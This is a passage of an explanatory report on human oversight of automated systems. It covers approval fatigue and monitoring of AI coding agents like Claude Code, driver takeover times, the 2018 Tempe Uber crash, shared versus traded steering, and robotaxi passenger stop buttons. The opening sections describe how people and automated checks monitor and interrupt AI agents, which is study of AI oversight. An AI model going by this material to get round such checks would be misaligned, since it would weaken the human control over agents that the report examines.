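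The later evidence mostly supports Green on accuracy, but there are other reasons to have a reviewer, even if the error rate stays the same. Someone who is refused a benefit may need a person who can listen to facts missing from the data, give reasons and answer for the decision. Green accepts that automated decisions can threaten due process and that ethical judgements about individuals require a human.

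Green objects to relying on appeals because they come after the harm, they are slow, and many people lack the knowledge or money to bring one. These problems seem a better reason to improve appeals than to abandon them, though a reviewer with no time or authority provides no accountability either. The defence is weaker for driverless cars, because an appeal can restore a benefit but cannot undo a collision. Human intervention in the driving therefore has to be justified mainly by its results, whatever role laws such as the EU's AI Act give to oversight.

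### From approving each step to watching and interrupting

AI coding agents write software and run commands on a developer's computer. When an agent asks the developer to approve every action, the constant requests lead to what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue," in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's own agent, approve 97% of requests to carry out a single action. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5%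 when it came after 50 or more requests.

An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, and testers blocked only six that it had let through, so adding the testers would have raised the catch rate by less than one percentage point. However, Anthropic sells the product, and the testers were not protecting their own work. The experiment also covers only one side of the break-even condition, because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

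People check some requests more carefully than others. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They may read plans because these come up less often than commands and concern something they care about.

As developers gain experience with an AI agent, they tend to approve fewer actions in advance and interrupt more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let the agent work without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent). In the terms used for weapons and cars, these developers have moved from in the loop to on the loop. Anthropic therefore argues that rules should focus on whether people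 can monitor the agent and intervene, rather than require them to approve every action.

The interruption figures are weaker evidence of good oversight than they look. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input. The data don't measure how many serious errors users missed. On complex tasks, the agent stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it, so part of the developer's role is to respond when the agent asks.

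People who check one kind of AI work carefully do not always check another kind carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, who were not a representative sample. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than others. Many found supervision mentally demanding even though the agents reduced their workload.

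When the researchers asked what would persuade developers to give agents more freedom, over half of the answers called for limits on what the agent can do, a clear view of what it is doing, or a way to undo it. Software actions can usually be undone. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million agent actions, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, so a developer can often still fix a mistake noticed a minute late. A car at 100 km/h travels more than a kilometre and a half in that minute, so its supervisor may notice a mistake too late to correct it.

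## How well can a person in the car supervise it and take over?

A person supervising a car usually has only a few seconds to correct it. In experiments, drivers take about three seconds on average to act on the controls after a warning or hazard, but some are not yet driving safely at that point. Supervising is harder without a warning, because the person has to notice the problem alone, perhaps after many trips on which the car made no mistakes.

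### How long a takeover takes

A driver who is reading messages on a phone when the car sounds a takeover request has to notice the sound, look up, understand what is ahead and decide whether to brake or steer. They also have to put the phone down and get their hands and feet to the controls. Then they have to bring the car onto a steady, safe path. Some of these steps overlap, since the driver can reach for the wheel while still searching the road.

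Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 520 average takeover times from 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Takeover time was measured from the request to take over, or from the hazard if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels about 75 metres. The 520 averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

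Much of that spread reflects how much time the drivers had. In an earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers who had three seconds took 1.14 seconds on average, and those who had seven took 3.04. The slowest average comes from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. A slow takeover can mean the driver first checked the mirrors and sat up properly, and a fast one may be a response to an emergency.

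Other differences show up when experimenters change one condition and hold the rest constant:

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 seconds slower |
| Watching or reading something hands-free | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Being able to anticipate the request | 0.54 seconds faster |
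| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second faster |
| A request with sound, instead of a visual one only | 1.41 seconds faster |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and sound each come from five or fewer studies. The phone result is better supported and has a simple physical explanation, since drivers in one experiment took longer to move their arms from another task to the steering wheel than to perceive and process the request to take over. Age had no consistent effect, perhaps because older drivers react more slowly but start sooner out of caution.

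The effect of practice suggests that the overall average is too optimistic. Most of the experiments tested the same people under several conditions, so many of the recorded takeovers were not the participant's first. On the road, drivers might face their first urgent takeover after months of uneventful trips.

### Why hands on the wheel are not yet control

Many of these experiments count the takeover as complete once the driver turns the wheel by two degrees or pushes the brake pedal a tenth of the way down. A startled driver can do either without seeing a lorry in the next lane. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which drivers who were short of time or mentally overloaded responded quickly but dangerously, by braking or swerving hard. They recommend that researchers also report how close each driver came to a collision and how violently the car moved.

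Averages also obscure the slowest responses, such as that of a driver who has fallen asleep, and crashes depend on these. Participants who never reacted are left out of the averages altogether. Conditions with a longer average response time also had a wider spread, with a correlation of 0.82, so a design that slightly slows the typical driver may delay the slowest drivers much more.

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. In a simulator nobody can get hurt, so participants may feel less pressure to react quickly. For these reasons, Zhang and colleagues decline to say how much time would be safe. But one earlier review called anything under seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another called ten seconds adequate.

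### Ten seconds, and then the car stops itself

UN Regulation 157, the international rule for level 3 lane keeping on motorways, also uses a figure of ten seconds. The car keeps driving after a takeover request. If the driver does not respond, the car waits at least ten seconds from the start of the request before it begins to stop, usually in its lane with the hazard lights on.

The rule's ten seconds apply only to problems the car can predict, such as reaching the end of the stretch of road where the system works. After a severe fault, the car may begin stopping at once, and if a collision is imminent, it must brake or steer away without waiting for the driver.

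To give ten seconds' notice, the software has to recognise the problem about 360 metres ahead at 130 km/h, or about 170 metres ahead at 60 km/h. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, mention this as a reason Mercedes-Benz limited its first level 3 system to 60 km/h on certain motorways. Ten seconds is far more than the 2.72-second average, but only about half the time drivers took in the experiment with the 60-second countdown. Some drivers will probably still be getting ready when the car begins to slow.

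Most driving automation on sale is still level 2 rather than level 3, according to *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026). Level 2 drivers, like the safety drivers of self-driving test cars, may get no warning that they need to take over.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental ADS. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data and cameras to reconstruct the last six seconds before the crash.

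| Seconds before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 71 km/h | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 72 km/h | The software classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | It sees an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer around it |
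| 1.2 | 70 km/h | It sees a bicycle directly in the car's path and holds back braking for one second |
| About 1 | | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | The car sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 63 km/h | Vasquez turns the wheel |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors had detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the software could not predict her path. Whenever it classified her as a different kind of object, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it often treated her as stationary. Uber's engineers had also not designed the system to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

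Uber deliberately built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, which can injure the people inside. When a hazard called for very hard braking, the software paused to check the hazard and to give the safety driver time to act, but it did not alert the driver that the pause had begun. If a collision still looked unavoidable after the pause, the software did not brake hard to make it less severe.

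The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to both companies, the two systems' radars could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. With Volvo's braking on, the car would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three, though the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

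That left Vasquez, who was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, and she glanced there 23 times in roughly the last three minutes before the crash. Herzberg appears in the car's video only about two seconds before impact, but the investigators found that a person could have seen much further than the video shows. They concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

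A rough calculation suggests that an attentive driver could have stopped in time. On that road the car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared, enough to stop from 71 km/h in 22 metres. A driver who saw Herzberg when the radar detected her would have had about four and a half seconds before they needed to brake, well over the average takeover time. By the time Vasquez looked up, even instant full braking could hardly have stopped the car in time.

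Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the automation driving. The NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency and criticised Uber for doing little to prevent it. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one less than five months before the crash, while some competitors still used two. Uber had cameras pointed at its safety drivers but rarely reviewed the footage. After the crash, it put a second person back in each car, began monitoring drivers' attention in real time and left Volvo's braking switched on.

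### Who took the blame

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, Herzberg's decision to cross there, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing as contributing factors. The Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. That office had taken over the charging decision because the local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber.

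Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and she pleaded not guilty, according to DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers told the court that she had been looking at a work messaging program while the show played on another phone. One of them also argued that Uber shared the blame because a crash was "not a question of if but when" without a second employee in the car.

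In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can bear the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the system and the people who built it. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

The Tempe crash only partly fits this idea. Vasquez had a clear view and a working brake pedal, and she chose to watch television, so she had more control than the term implies. But Uber had removed her colleague from the car and designed it to rely on her in the emergencies where it held back its own brakes. It was also predictable that someone would stop paying attention after dozens of uneventful trips. The NTSB's account spreads responsibility across these decisions, but the criminal case ended with only Vasquez convicted,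 though she had the least say over the design.

The public may judge similarly. In a study that de Winter and colleagues cite, participants read about a crash that followed a sudden automation failure and that an alert driver could have prevented. They blamed the driver more than the manufacturer or the lawmakers.

### A supervisor without pedals

When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, its safety monitors rode in the front passenger seat. They could order the car to stop or pull over, but they had no pedals and could not take over the driving as Vasquez could. A monitor in this position doesn't have to choose between braking and steering, which may save a moment, but can help only when stopping is the right response. Like a safety driver, the monitor also has to notice the problem unaided.

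Tesla's crash record doesn't show how well the monitors in its robotaxis intervened. In the service's first months, the company reported several crashes to the US road safety regulator but withheld its descriptions of them, so outsiders could not tell whether a monitor had tried to intervene. Even a complete crash count would be hard to interpret without the number of times monitors stopped the car, because it would leave out the software errors that monitors corrected in time.

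### Taking turns or steering together

Vasquez and the software took turns driving, which is called *traded control*. The alternative is *shared control*, in which the person and the automation perform the same task at the same time. In the version most studied in cars, a motor turns the steering wheel towards the path the automation has calculated. The driver holds the wheel, feels the force and can push against it. Lane-keeping systems that nudge the wheel are a simple example already on sale.

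In a paper that De Winter and colleagues wrote as a debate, Abbink argues for shared control as long as the law holds drivers responsible for the car. A driver with both hands on the wheel can feel what the automation is about to do and correct it without switching it off. A simulator experiment in which the automation failed without warning just before a curve supports this. The drivers who shared the steering stayed in their lane, while all those who had handed it over went off the road.

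De Winter replies that such failures are rare, and that a design that keeps the driver involved also lets the driver make mistakes. The argument draws on another simulator experiment, on swerving to avoid a pedestrian. De Winter assumes that the automation swerves correctly in 99% of emergencies and steers into oncoming traffic in the other 1%. In 1,000 emergencies, de Winter would expect 10 collisions if the automation steered alone, 55 if it shared the steering with the driver and pushed the wheel firmly, and 228 if it pushed gently.

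Shared control did worse because it still needed the driver to steer properly, so the break-even problem applies here too. The 99% figure is an assumption, but de Winter calculates that the automation alone would still cause fewer collisions if it were right only 75% of the time.

Shared control has other drawbacks. In one simulator study, drivers averaged 113 km/h with steering support and 106 km/h without it. If the car starts to change lanes and the driver doesn't want to, they steer against each other, and an annoyed driver may switch the system off. There is also little direct evidence for Abbink's claim that shared control keeps drivers mentally engaged. Petermeijer, who tries to reconcile the two positions, points out that a driver could have their hands on the wheel while thinking about something else.

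Petermeijer hypothesizes that the best arrangement depends on how much warning the car can give. It makes sense for the driver and the car to take turns driving on a motorway, where the car can often foresee its limits and bring itself to a safe stop. Where the car may err without warning, it is better for the driver to be steering already, and in the busiest city streets the driver may have to do without either system. This is plausible because Abbink agrees that taking turns is best once the automation is reliable enough for manufacturers to accept responsibility. The two sides therefore disagree more about how soon cars will be that reliable than about steering.

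### Being in control and feeling in control

George and colleagues compared the two arrangements in a simulator, using the idea of *meaningful human control*. An automated system is under such control if its behaviour responds to the reasons of the relevant people, such as a driver's wish to leave room for a cyclist, and if responsibility for what it does can be traced to at least one person.

The 24 participants wore virtual-reality headsets and repeatedly overtook slower traffic on a two-way country road at a fixed 50 km/h. They could steer but not brake. In every automated trial, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning and would have hit them unless the driver intervened. With shared control, the driver and the automation turned the wheel together. With traded control, the automation disengaged as soon as the driver pushed hard enough and re-engaged after the driver relaxed.

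With shared control, drivers reacted considerably sooner, used less force at the wheel and kept a longer margin before a collision. Some of the difference in reaction time may come from measurement, because the researchers detected the driver's response differently in the two modes. The automation was also always wrong at the critical moment, so the experiment tested whether drivers could catch an error but not how often they would spoil a correct manoeuvre, which is the core of de Winter's objection.

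After each trial, the drivers scored statements such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle" from 1 to 10. They tended to give shared control higher scores for control, safety and trust, although the researchers regard these comparisons as exploratory. The researchers had predicted 15 links between behaviour and feelings but confirmed only one: the more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. The automation was following a path recorded in advance, so it had no understanding of the driver.

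Contrary to the researchers' expectations, drivers felt more in control in trials where they reacted later. George and colleagues suggest that late reactions call for larger corrections, which may make people more aware of their own influence. If so, drivers could feel most in control when they come closest to losing it. The participants were 23 to 36 years old, came from one university's community and drove for about 14 minutes in the main trials, so the finding needs testing on other people and over longer periods.

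The drivers also felt highly responsible in both modes. The researchers had told them beforehand that they had to intervene when the car behaved unsafely, and this seems to have been enough to make them feel this way, even though the automation's design may have made intervening harder. A carmaker could probably produce the same feeling with a warning in the manual, but the warning would not help the driver notice a motorcyclist in time.

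## What happens when a passenger presses the stop button?

When a passenger presses the stop button in a driverless taxi, they are only requesting a stop. The software keeps steering and braking until the car is stationary, whereas a driver who takes over from the automation controls the brakes and the wheel.

The clearest public account of the steps is the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Passenger-Initiated Emergency Stop (PES) Behaviors* (2019), a two-page paper from an industry group that covers self-driving taxis. The consortium wants riders to have a stop control for emergencies they notice themselves, such as a fire in the cabin, a violent fellow passenger, a collapsing bridge or an earthquake. None of these is an error by the car, although people want a stop control in large part because they fear such errors.

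### From the press to the standstill

The recommended sequence runs as follows:

1. The passenger requests a stop.
2. The car responds at once, by slowing down or by announcing that it is about to stop.
3. The software looks for a place outside the traffic lane that is available immediately and keeps the risk low.
4. If there is no such place, the car stops in its current lane (a stop in path).
5. The car switches on its hazard lights and warns the passengers, on a screen or through a loudspeaker, that other vehicles may pass close by.
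6. The car stays where it is until somebody with authority, such as the fleet operator, allows it to go on.

The consortium is firmest about steps 3 and 4. It presents the hazard lights, the warning and the operator's release only as options for developers, and it describes the whole paper as interim work.

The early response in step 2 matters because finding a stopping place takes time. A passenger who presses the button and notices no response may assume that it is broken, press it again or reach for the door.

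The consortium does not define "immediately". At 50 km/h, a car that spends two seconds looking for a place to stop travels about 30 metres, and one that spends thirty seconds travels more than 400. The longer search is more likely to find a lay-by, but it could be far too long for someone sitting in smoke.

Once the car has stopped, it must be able to stay put even if it loses power, since it could otherwise roll away on a hill. The consortium also suggests that cabin sensors could detect a danger and start a stop in path without anyone pressing the button.

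It leaves open whether passengers should be able to cancel a stop they have ordered. If a toddler hits the button on a fast road, a parent who could cancel the stop immediately might keep the car from stopping in traffic. But if one passenger is attacking another, the attacker could cancel the victim's request.

### A stop, a call or both

A year later, a second industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), recommended in an SAE publication that every fleet car designed to run at level 4 or 5 have a passenger emergency stop, an emergency call, or both (AVSC, 2020). Its executive director, Edward Straub, explained the difference in WardsAuto's *Paving the Way for Passenger Options in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). The stop brings the car to a controlled halt, and fleet staff may restart it afterwards. The call connects the passenger to fleet staff, who can reroute the car or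 have it pull over.

The AVSC's recommendation is less demanding than the 2019 paper, which called for a stop control in every such taxi. A car can meet the recommendation even if its passengers have to reach a member of staff before they can stop it. A staff member who can see the road may choose a better response than a frightened passenger would, but has to answer the call first. The AVSC acknowledged that the industry had not agreed on how to balance passengers' control against unexpected results in traffic.

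Straub compares the two controls to the stop and call buttons in a lift, which let passengers stop it or ask for help without making them responsible for how it runs. The comparison describes the passenger's responsibility well but understates the danger, because a stopped car, unlike a stopped lift, can be hit by traffic behind it.

According to ANSI, the US standards institute, the AVSC also wants the emergency controls to be noticeably different from the controls for ordinary changes, such as a new route.

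### Why the button shouldn't cut the power

The red emergency stop buttons on factory machines follow an international standard, ISO 13850. According to *Safety of machinery*, a summary by the standards retailer iTeh, a single human action must be enough to trigger the stop, which must work at all times and override the machine's other functions. The stop stays in force until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine.

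A related standard, IEC 60204-1, sorts stops into categories, which the sensor maker Leuze lists on its website. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has come to a controlled stop, then cuts it. A category 2 stop is also controlled but leaves the power on, and the standard treats it as a separate control function from the emergency stop.

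Cutting the power works as an emergency stop for a bench saw, because the blade runs down and the saw stays where it is, but a car that loses power to its motor keeps rolling. From 50 km/h on a level road, it would coast for several hundred metres, compared with about 20 metres under firm braking. If the computers and powered steering also shut down, nothing would keep the car in its lane or find a space at the kerb. Brakes that engaged automatically when the power failed would shorten the distance, but nobody could choose where the car stopped.

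A moving car therefore needs power at least until it is stationary, as in category 1, and then for the hazard lights, the intercom and the electric door controls. This makes the passenger's stop most like category 2, so it would not count as an emergency stop in a factory. ISO (2015) also excludes machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, which might include a driverless car on some roads.

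Some of the factory rules carry over. The operator's release in the consortium's sequence does the same job as the manual reset, since it keeps the car from driving off while somebody is climbing out. According to iTeh's *EN ISO 13850:2015* (2015), the European edition of the standard says the stop must not interfere with other protection, such as the release of trapped people. In a taxi, this would mean the doors must still be able to open.

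### A pause instead of a stop

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, proposes letting users make an "intervention", which temporarily changes what an automated system does without shutting it down. The system stays active in the background and resumes after a set period, after a particular event or when the user tells it to. In one example, a driver pauses automatic parking while a group of small children walks past.

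Herrmann's other main example is a lorry's automatic brakes. When cars join a motorway close in front of a lorry, the system may brake unnecessarily, so some drivers switch it off and then forget to switch it on again. An intervention button would suspend the system for a preset time and signal when it was working again.

The argument against relying on an emergency stop is that people avoid using it because stopping and restarting can be slow and expensive, so they let a process run even when they have doubts about it. Herrmann developed the scheme by analysis, not experiment, and reports no measurements of this, but a robotaxi rider might plausibly think the same way. Someone who isn't sure whether they can smell smoke may hesitate to press a button that ends the trip, leaves them at the roadside and starts a conversation with a stranger. They might be more willing to press one that made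 the car pull over for a minute.

If stopping the car had few consequences, riders would probably do it more casually, which the consortium wants to discourage. It is also riskier for a car to resume automatically when it is carrying passengers than when it is parking. If a rider pauses the car because they feel sick, it must not set off again while they are leaning out of the door.

### What the companies provide

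Waymo (Alphabet's robotaxi company) describes its riders' controls in *In-car features*, Amazon's Zoox in its *Rider Manual* (2025), Tesla in its *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) and Motional in *Designing a Familiar and Intuitive Driverless Robotaxi Experience* (2021). For Baidu's Apollo Go, the sources are *Comparing Robotaxis*, by Smith, a law professor who rode in its cars in Wuhan in early 2025, and a customer FAQ from Dubai Taxi Company, which offers Apollo Go rides in Dubai.

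| Service | To end the trip early | For an emergency | Control described as stopping the car in its lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | "Pull over" in the app or on the car's screen | Call to Waymo's staff from the screen or the app | None |
| Zoox | "Pull Over" on the screen | Button above each row of seats that calls Zoox | None |
| Tesla Cybercab | "Pull Over" on the screen or in the app | Stop button in the ceiling, which makes the car pull over and calls Tesla | Door lever, pulled all the way up |
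| Motional | Physical button under each screen | Two ceiling buttons for a priority call | None |
| Apollo Go | New destination in the app | SOS option on the screen (Wuhan); button that reaches the police (Dubai) | None |

Most of these companies give passengers a way to make the car pull over and a way to call for help. When a passenger presses a "pull over" button, the software chooses when and where to stop. Waymo riders can cancel the request while the car is looking for a spot. Smith found that a Waymo could take several minutes and several blocks to stop after a passenger asked it to pull over. A Waymo agent, who answered after several seconds, was also able to make the car pull over.

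At Zoox, staff speak to riders to confirm the request before the car pulls over, and the company warns that the car may not pull over immediately. Confirmation should catch accidental presses, but a rider who is being threatened may not be able to answer freely. Staff can watch and listen to the cabin, which might help. The emergency button connects riders to Zoox, not 911, but staff can call 911.

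The Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals. Despite its name, the Stop button sends the car a request to pull over, as the screen does, and ends the ride. Tesla tells riders in one part of its guide to keep this button for emergencies, but in another part lists it among the options when there is no immediate danger. Riders who are in imminent danger, or whose car hasn't responded to a request to pull over, can pull the door lever firmly all the way up. The car then stops in its lane as soon as it safely can, though it may pull over instead if it is travelling fast.

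Of these controls, the lever is the closest to the consortium's "stop in path", but it is also the mechanical door release, so a passenger has to open the door of a moving car to order the stop. Tesla warns that ending a trip improperly can cause an accident, serious injury or death. A light pull on the lever during the ride does nothing, so a panicking passenger has to know how hard to pull.

The cars can also stop without a request. According to Tesla's *Get Support With Robotaxi*, a robotaxi that detects a collision is designed to stop in its lane, switch on its hazard lights and connect to the company's staff, who call 911 if nobody in the car answers.

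The Motional controls come from a design the company published in 2021. When its cars returned to public service in Las Vegas in March 2026, they still had human supervision, which the chief executive planned to remove later that year (Major, 2026). The car also has a red emergency stop button, but it appears in the company's instructions for police and firefighters. Motional tells them to make sure the button is pulled up before they drive the car manually, which suggests that it stays down once pressed, like a factory button.

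Apollo Go seems to have given riders in Wuhan the least control. Smith could change the destination but apparently couldn't order the car to stop early, though he didn't ask the staff to stop it or try the SOS option. A call button also depends on someone answering, and one stranded rider could not get through during a breakdown of the Wuhan fleet, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*.

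The AVSC hoped that common features would make such controls easier to use, but the controls still differ between companies. The ceiling button in a Zoox calls the staff, while the one in a Cybercab makes the car pull over. MOIA, a German operator that still has safety drivers on board, fits a red "SOS/Stop" button above the seat and tells riders that it connects them with the control centre (MOIA's *In urgent cases, you can reach the fleet control center*). A passenger used to one of these services could easily press the wrong control in another.

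### "Please exit now"

In 2025, Becky Navarro and her companions were riding in a Waymo in Austin, Texas, when it stopped and would not move. In a video Navarro posted on TikTok, she argues with a support agent while the car's screen displays "please exit now" and a voice warns of approaching vehicles. Navarro said that they were on the MoPac Expressway, with other drivers honking at them, and that the car stayed locked until she threatened to broadcast live.

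Waymo gave a different account in IBTimes UK's *Passengers Say They Were Trapped In Driverless Taxi Stopped Mid-Street*. It said the passengers had pressed "pull over" and the car had moved to the side of a road with a 30 mph (48 km/h) limit and a sidewalk. It also said they could have got out at any time by pulling the handle twice, once to unlock the door and once to open it, and that its staff never unlocked the door remotely.

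The two accounts differ on the kind of road and on whether the door was locked, and the published report doesn't settle either point. Even if Waymo's account is entirely correct, the stop went badly. The passengers either didn't know how to open the door or didn't trust that it was safe to. They wanted the car to drive on, but the agent on the line did not get it moving. Passengers need a clear way to undo a "pull over" request, and if the door opens only on the second pull, they need a label saying so that they can read even when frightened.

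People outside the car sometimes cause the opposite problem by preventing it from moving when a rider wants to leave. After several passengers were harassed this way, a Waymo spokesperson said that riders can change their destination or call 911 through the app, which also alerts the company's staff, according to Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves*.

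### Who may give the order?

A taxi driver can refuse to let a child out on a motorway. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, asks who should make such judgements when there is no driver. Koopman's *I have to get out NOW from my autonomous vehicle* (2022) begins with the many reasons a passenger might want to get out, such as claustrophobia, a cabin fire or a threatening fellow passenger. Some people will have bad reasons, such as wanting to block traffic or to reach a bridge that has no footpath. Koopman thinks it is hopeless to list and weigh every case in advance.

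One difficulty is deciding how old a passenger must be to stop the car. Koopman would not let an eight-year-old leave a school vehicle in the middle of a highway to avoid going to school. But a 14-year-old might be mature enough to order a stop when the car is heading into floodwater, or to get a younger sibling out of a cabin full of smoke. Any cut-off between these ages would be somewhat arbitrary. Tesla avoids the hardest cases by not allowing children under 13 in the Cybercab.

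Drunk passengers are another problem. The car could disable the override when a passenger is drunk, or the law could forbid drunk people from boarding a car that has one. Either rule would restrict people who have a very good reason to take a driverless taxi. Requiring a sober, licensed driver in every car would solve the problem but defeat much of the purpose of a driverless car.

Even when the passenger is a sober adult, it is not obvious whether the door should open if they want to get out at a red light. Koopman asks whether the passenger could get around a locked door by changing the destination, and whether that should be possible if a parent chose the original destination.

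The usual answer is to let remote staff decide, but Koopman doubts this would work at scale. The staff are expensive, and a passenger in danger may have to wait in a queue. A natural disaster could bring distress calls from many cars at once, and on New Year's Eve the staff would have to work out which callers were drunk.

These questions become easier if the design separates stopping from getting out, which Tesla's lever combines. When a child or a drunk passenger orders a controlled stop, the software still chooses where to stop, so a mistaken press in a quiet street may delay the trip by only a few minutes. There is no such safeguard when a door opens at speed. It therefore seems reasonable to let almost anyone request a stop, but to be much stricter about opening the doors while the car is moving.

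The 2019 consortium distinguishes misuse, in which passengers use the stop control wrongly because they don't understand it, from abuse, in which they deliberately defeat a safety measure to get something the designers didn't intend. It would presume that any use outside an emergency is one or the other. To discourage both, it suggests warning labels, careful placement and a control that takes two separate motions, such as lifting a cover and then pressing. It admits that nobody yet knows which deterrents work best, and says that rules like those for emergency stops on trains may be necessary. MOIA already tells riders that it may exclude them from its trials if they misuse its red button.

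An ordinary "pull over" button probably also prevents some misuse of the emergency stop, because it gives a rider who spots a friend on the pavement another way to stop the car.

### Riders who can't see or reach the button

The deterrents can conflict with the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's other principle, that the stop should be reasonably accessible and always available. A button in the ceiling is hard to hit by accident, but it is hard to reach for someone who can't raise an arm. A stop that takes two motions is harder to use for someone with little strength in their hands. The consortium asks developers to consider such limits but doesn't suggest how to resolve the conflict.

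Researchers at Loughborough University and the research company Lacuna studied what passengers would need in an emergency. The UK Department for Transport published their report, *User requirements to enable passengers of automated passenger services* (2025). The researchers recruited 91 people from the English Midlands, including 10 children aged 8 to 17 who came with their parents. The sample included people with physical, hearing and vision impairments and neurodivergent people, such as those with autism or dyslexia.

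The participants wore virtual-reality headsets and sat in a simulated self-driving taxi, either alone or in groups of four. Each went through three of six emergencies. These lasted 10 to 15 seconds, and the researchers repeated them so that people had time to take them in. A moderator asked the participants to say what they were thinking and what they would do, and discussed it with them afterwards.

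The researchers concluded that disabled people, older adults and children were the most likely to have serious difficulty without a driver. The disabled participants' needs differed sharply:

- People with physical impairments needed doors that unlock automatically, reliable ramps and a clear way out.
- Those with impaired vision needed spoken guidance and audible alerts, because they might otherwise depend on a driver to tell them what was going on.
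- Participants with impaired hearing needed the same information on a screen, since a voice call to the staff could be useless to them.
- Neurodivergent people wanted calm, structured instructions that didn't overwhelm them.

An alarm loud enough to alert one passenger could make it harder for another to act. People who rarely use digital devices wanted physical buttons and an intercom, which would also help anyone whose phone had run out of battery. Motional's design meets some of these needs. It has raised shapes on the buttons under its screens and Braille on a call button outside the car.

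The study shows what participants thought they would need, but not whether they would manage. They could gesture with the hand controllers but not operate anything, so nobody had to find a stop button in a smoky cabin. Participants also had to be able to use public transport independently, which excluded some of the people who would depend most on a driver's help.

A stop button would not help the passengers in four of the six emergencies, because the car is already stationary or stops by itself. In these four, a pedestrian tries to open the door at a red light, another vehicle hits the taxi from behind, a flood blocks the road, or the car catches fire and stops but its doors won't open. The passengers would need a door that opens, a car that can drive away from an intruder, or somebody to tell them what to do. In the other two emergencies, a stranger sharing the taxi falls ill, or the car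 misses its stop and tries to drop the passengers further away.

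## Can a passenger's stop button prevent a crash?

A stop button could prevent some crashes, but nobody has shown that it does. There appears to be no controlled trial comparing crashes in cars with and without one, and no published figure for how often riders press one. Robotaxi companies don't report statistics on emergencies during rides, according to Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*. The available evidence consists of arithmetic, a few accidents and some small studies of how riders feel.

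### An hour in a fake robotaxi

The closest thing to a trial took place in Seoul. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *A Study on Anxiety about Using Robo-taxis*, took 28 people on a drive of about an hour in what the passengers believed was a robotaxi. An opaque screen hid the human driver. Passengers tapped a phone whenever they felt anxious.

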